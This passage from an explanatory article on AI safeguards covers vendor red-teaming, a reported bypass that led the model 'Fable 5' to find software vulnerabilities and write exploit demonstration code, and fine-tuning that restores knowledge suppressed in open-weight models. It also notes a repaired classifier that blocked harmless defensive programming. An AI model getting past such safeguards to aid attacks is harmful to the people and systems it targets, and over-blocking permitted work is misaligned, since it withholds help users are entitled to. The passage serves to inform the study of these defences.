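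Tests of deployed systems are usually more realistic than academic experiments. Skilled testers face the whole set of safeguards and can revise their methods after a failure. But the companies usually choose the testers, set the criteria and decide what to publish. They withhold the methods for good reason, since a detailed account could help attackers, and OpenAI says its full internal report contains such information. Without the methods, other researchers can't check how well the testers tried an encoding or repeat the test on the next model.

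### Repairing a hosted model

A company that hosts a model on its own servers can change the safeguards for everyone at once. After the release of Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, for example, Amazon researchers found a way past its safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

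Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

The bypass seems to have revealed a gap in the safeguards more than any special danger in the knowledge they guarded. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extremely strong.

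The 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report, so it does not show that the classifier would catch other rewordings. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's training on past-tense requests has the same limitation. The new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. By September, Anthropic had reduced such errors in Fable 5.1, though that model's classifiers still blocked more defensive programming work than those for Claude Opus 5.

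Because repairs can be this fast, a paper's reported success rate may be out of date by the time it appears. If the rate has fallen only because a classifier now recognises the published prompts, a slightly different rewrite might still work.

### Downloadable models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer without the classifiers, and no company can then monitor the conversations or close an account. The guardrails that Young tested can protect a business that offers an open-weight model to its customers, but they do nothing against an attacker with a private copy.

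A downloaded model comes only with the safeguards in its weights, and whoever downloads it can attack those directly. Che and colleagues found that, for nearly every unlearning method they tested, a few steps of fine-tuning recovered most of the suppressed knowledge. Models that O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on filtered data resisted much longer fine-tuning.

Filtering may protect other kinds of downloadable model less well than it protects language models. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but might not withstand fine-tuning. This does not contradict the result for language models, because protein models learn from biological sequences instead of prose.

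Protecting a hosted model also achieves less when people can download an open-weight model with similar abilities. In July 2026, AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Safeguards on a hosted model may therefore only delay wider access to an ability by months, unless the developers of open-weight models keep that ability out of their weights.

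If someone stole a hosted model's weights, they could run it without the company's classifiers, and it would lose most of its protection. This is one reason OpenAI encrypts copies of Astra and monitors its systems for attempts to steal them.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version after someone finds a flaw, but people who have already downloaded the old version can keep using it.
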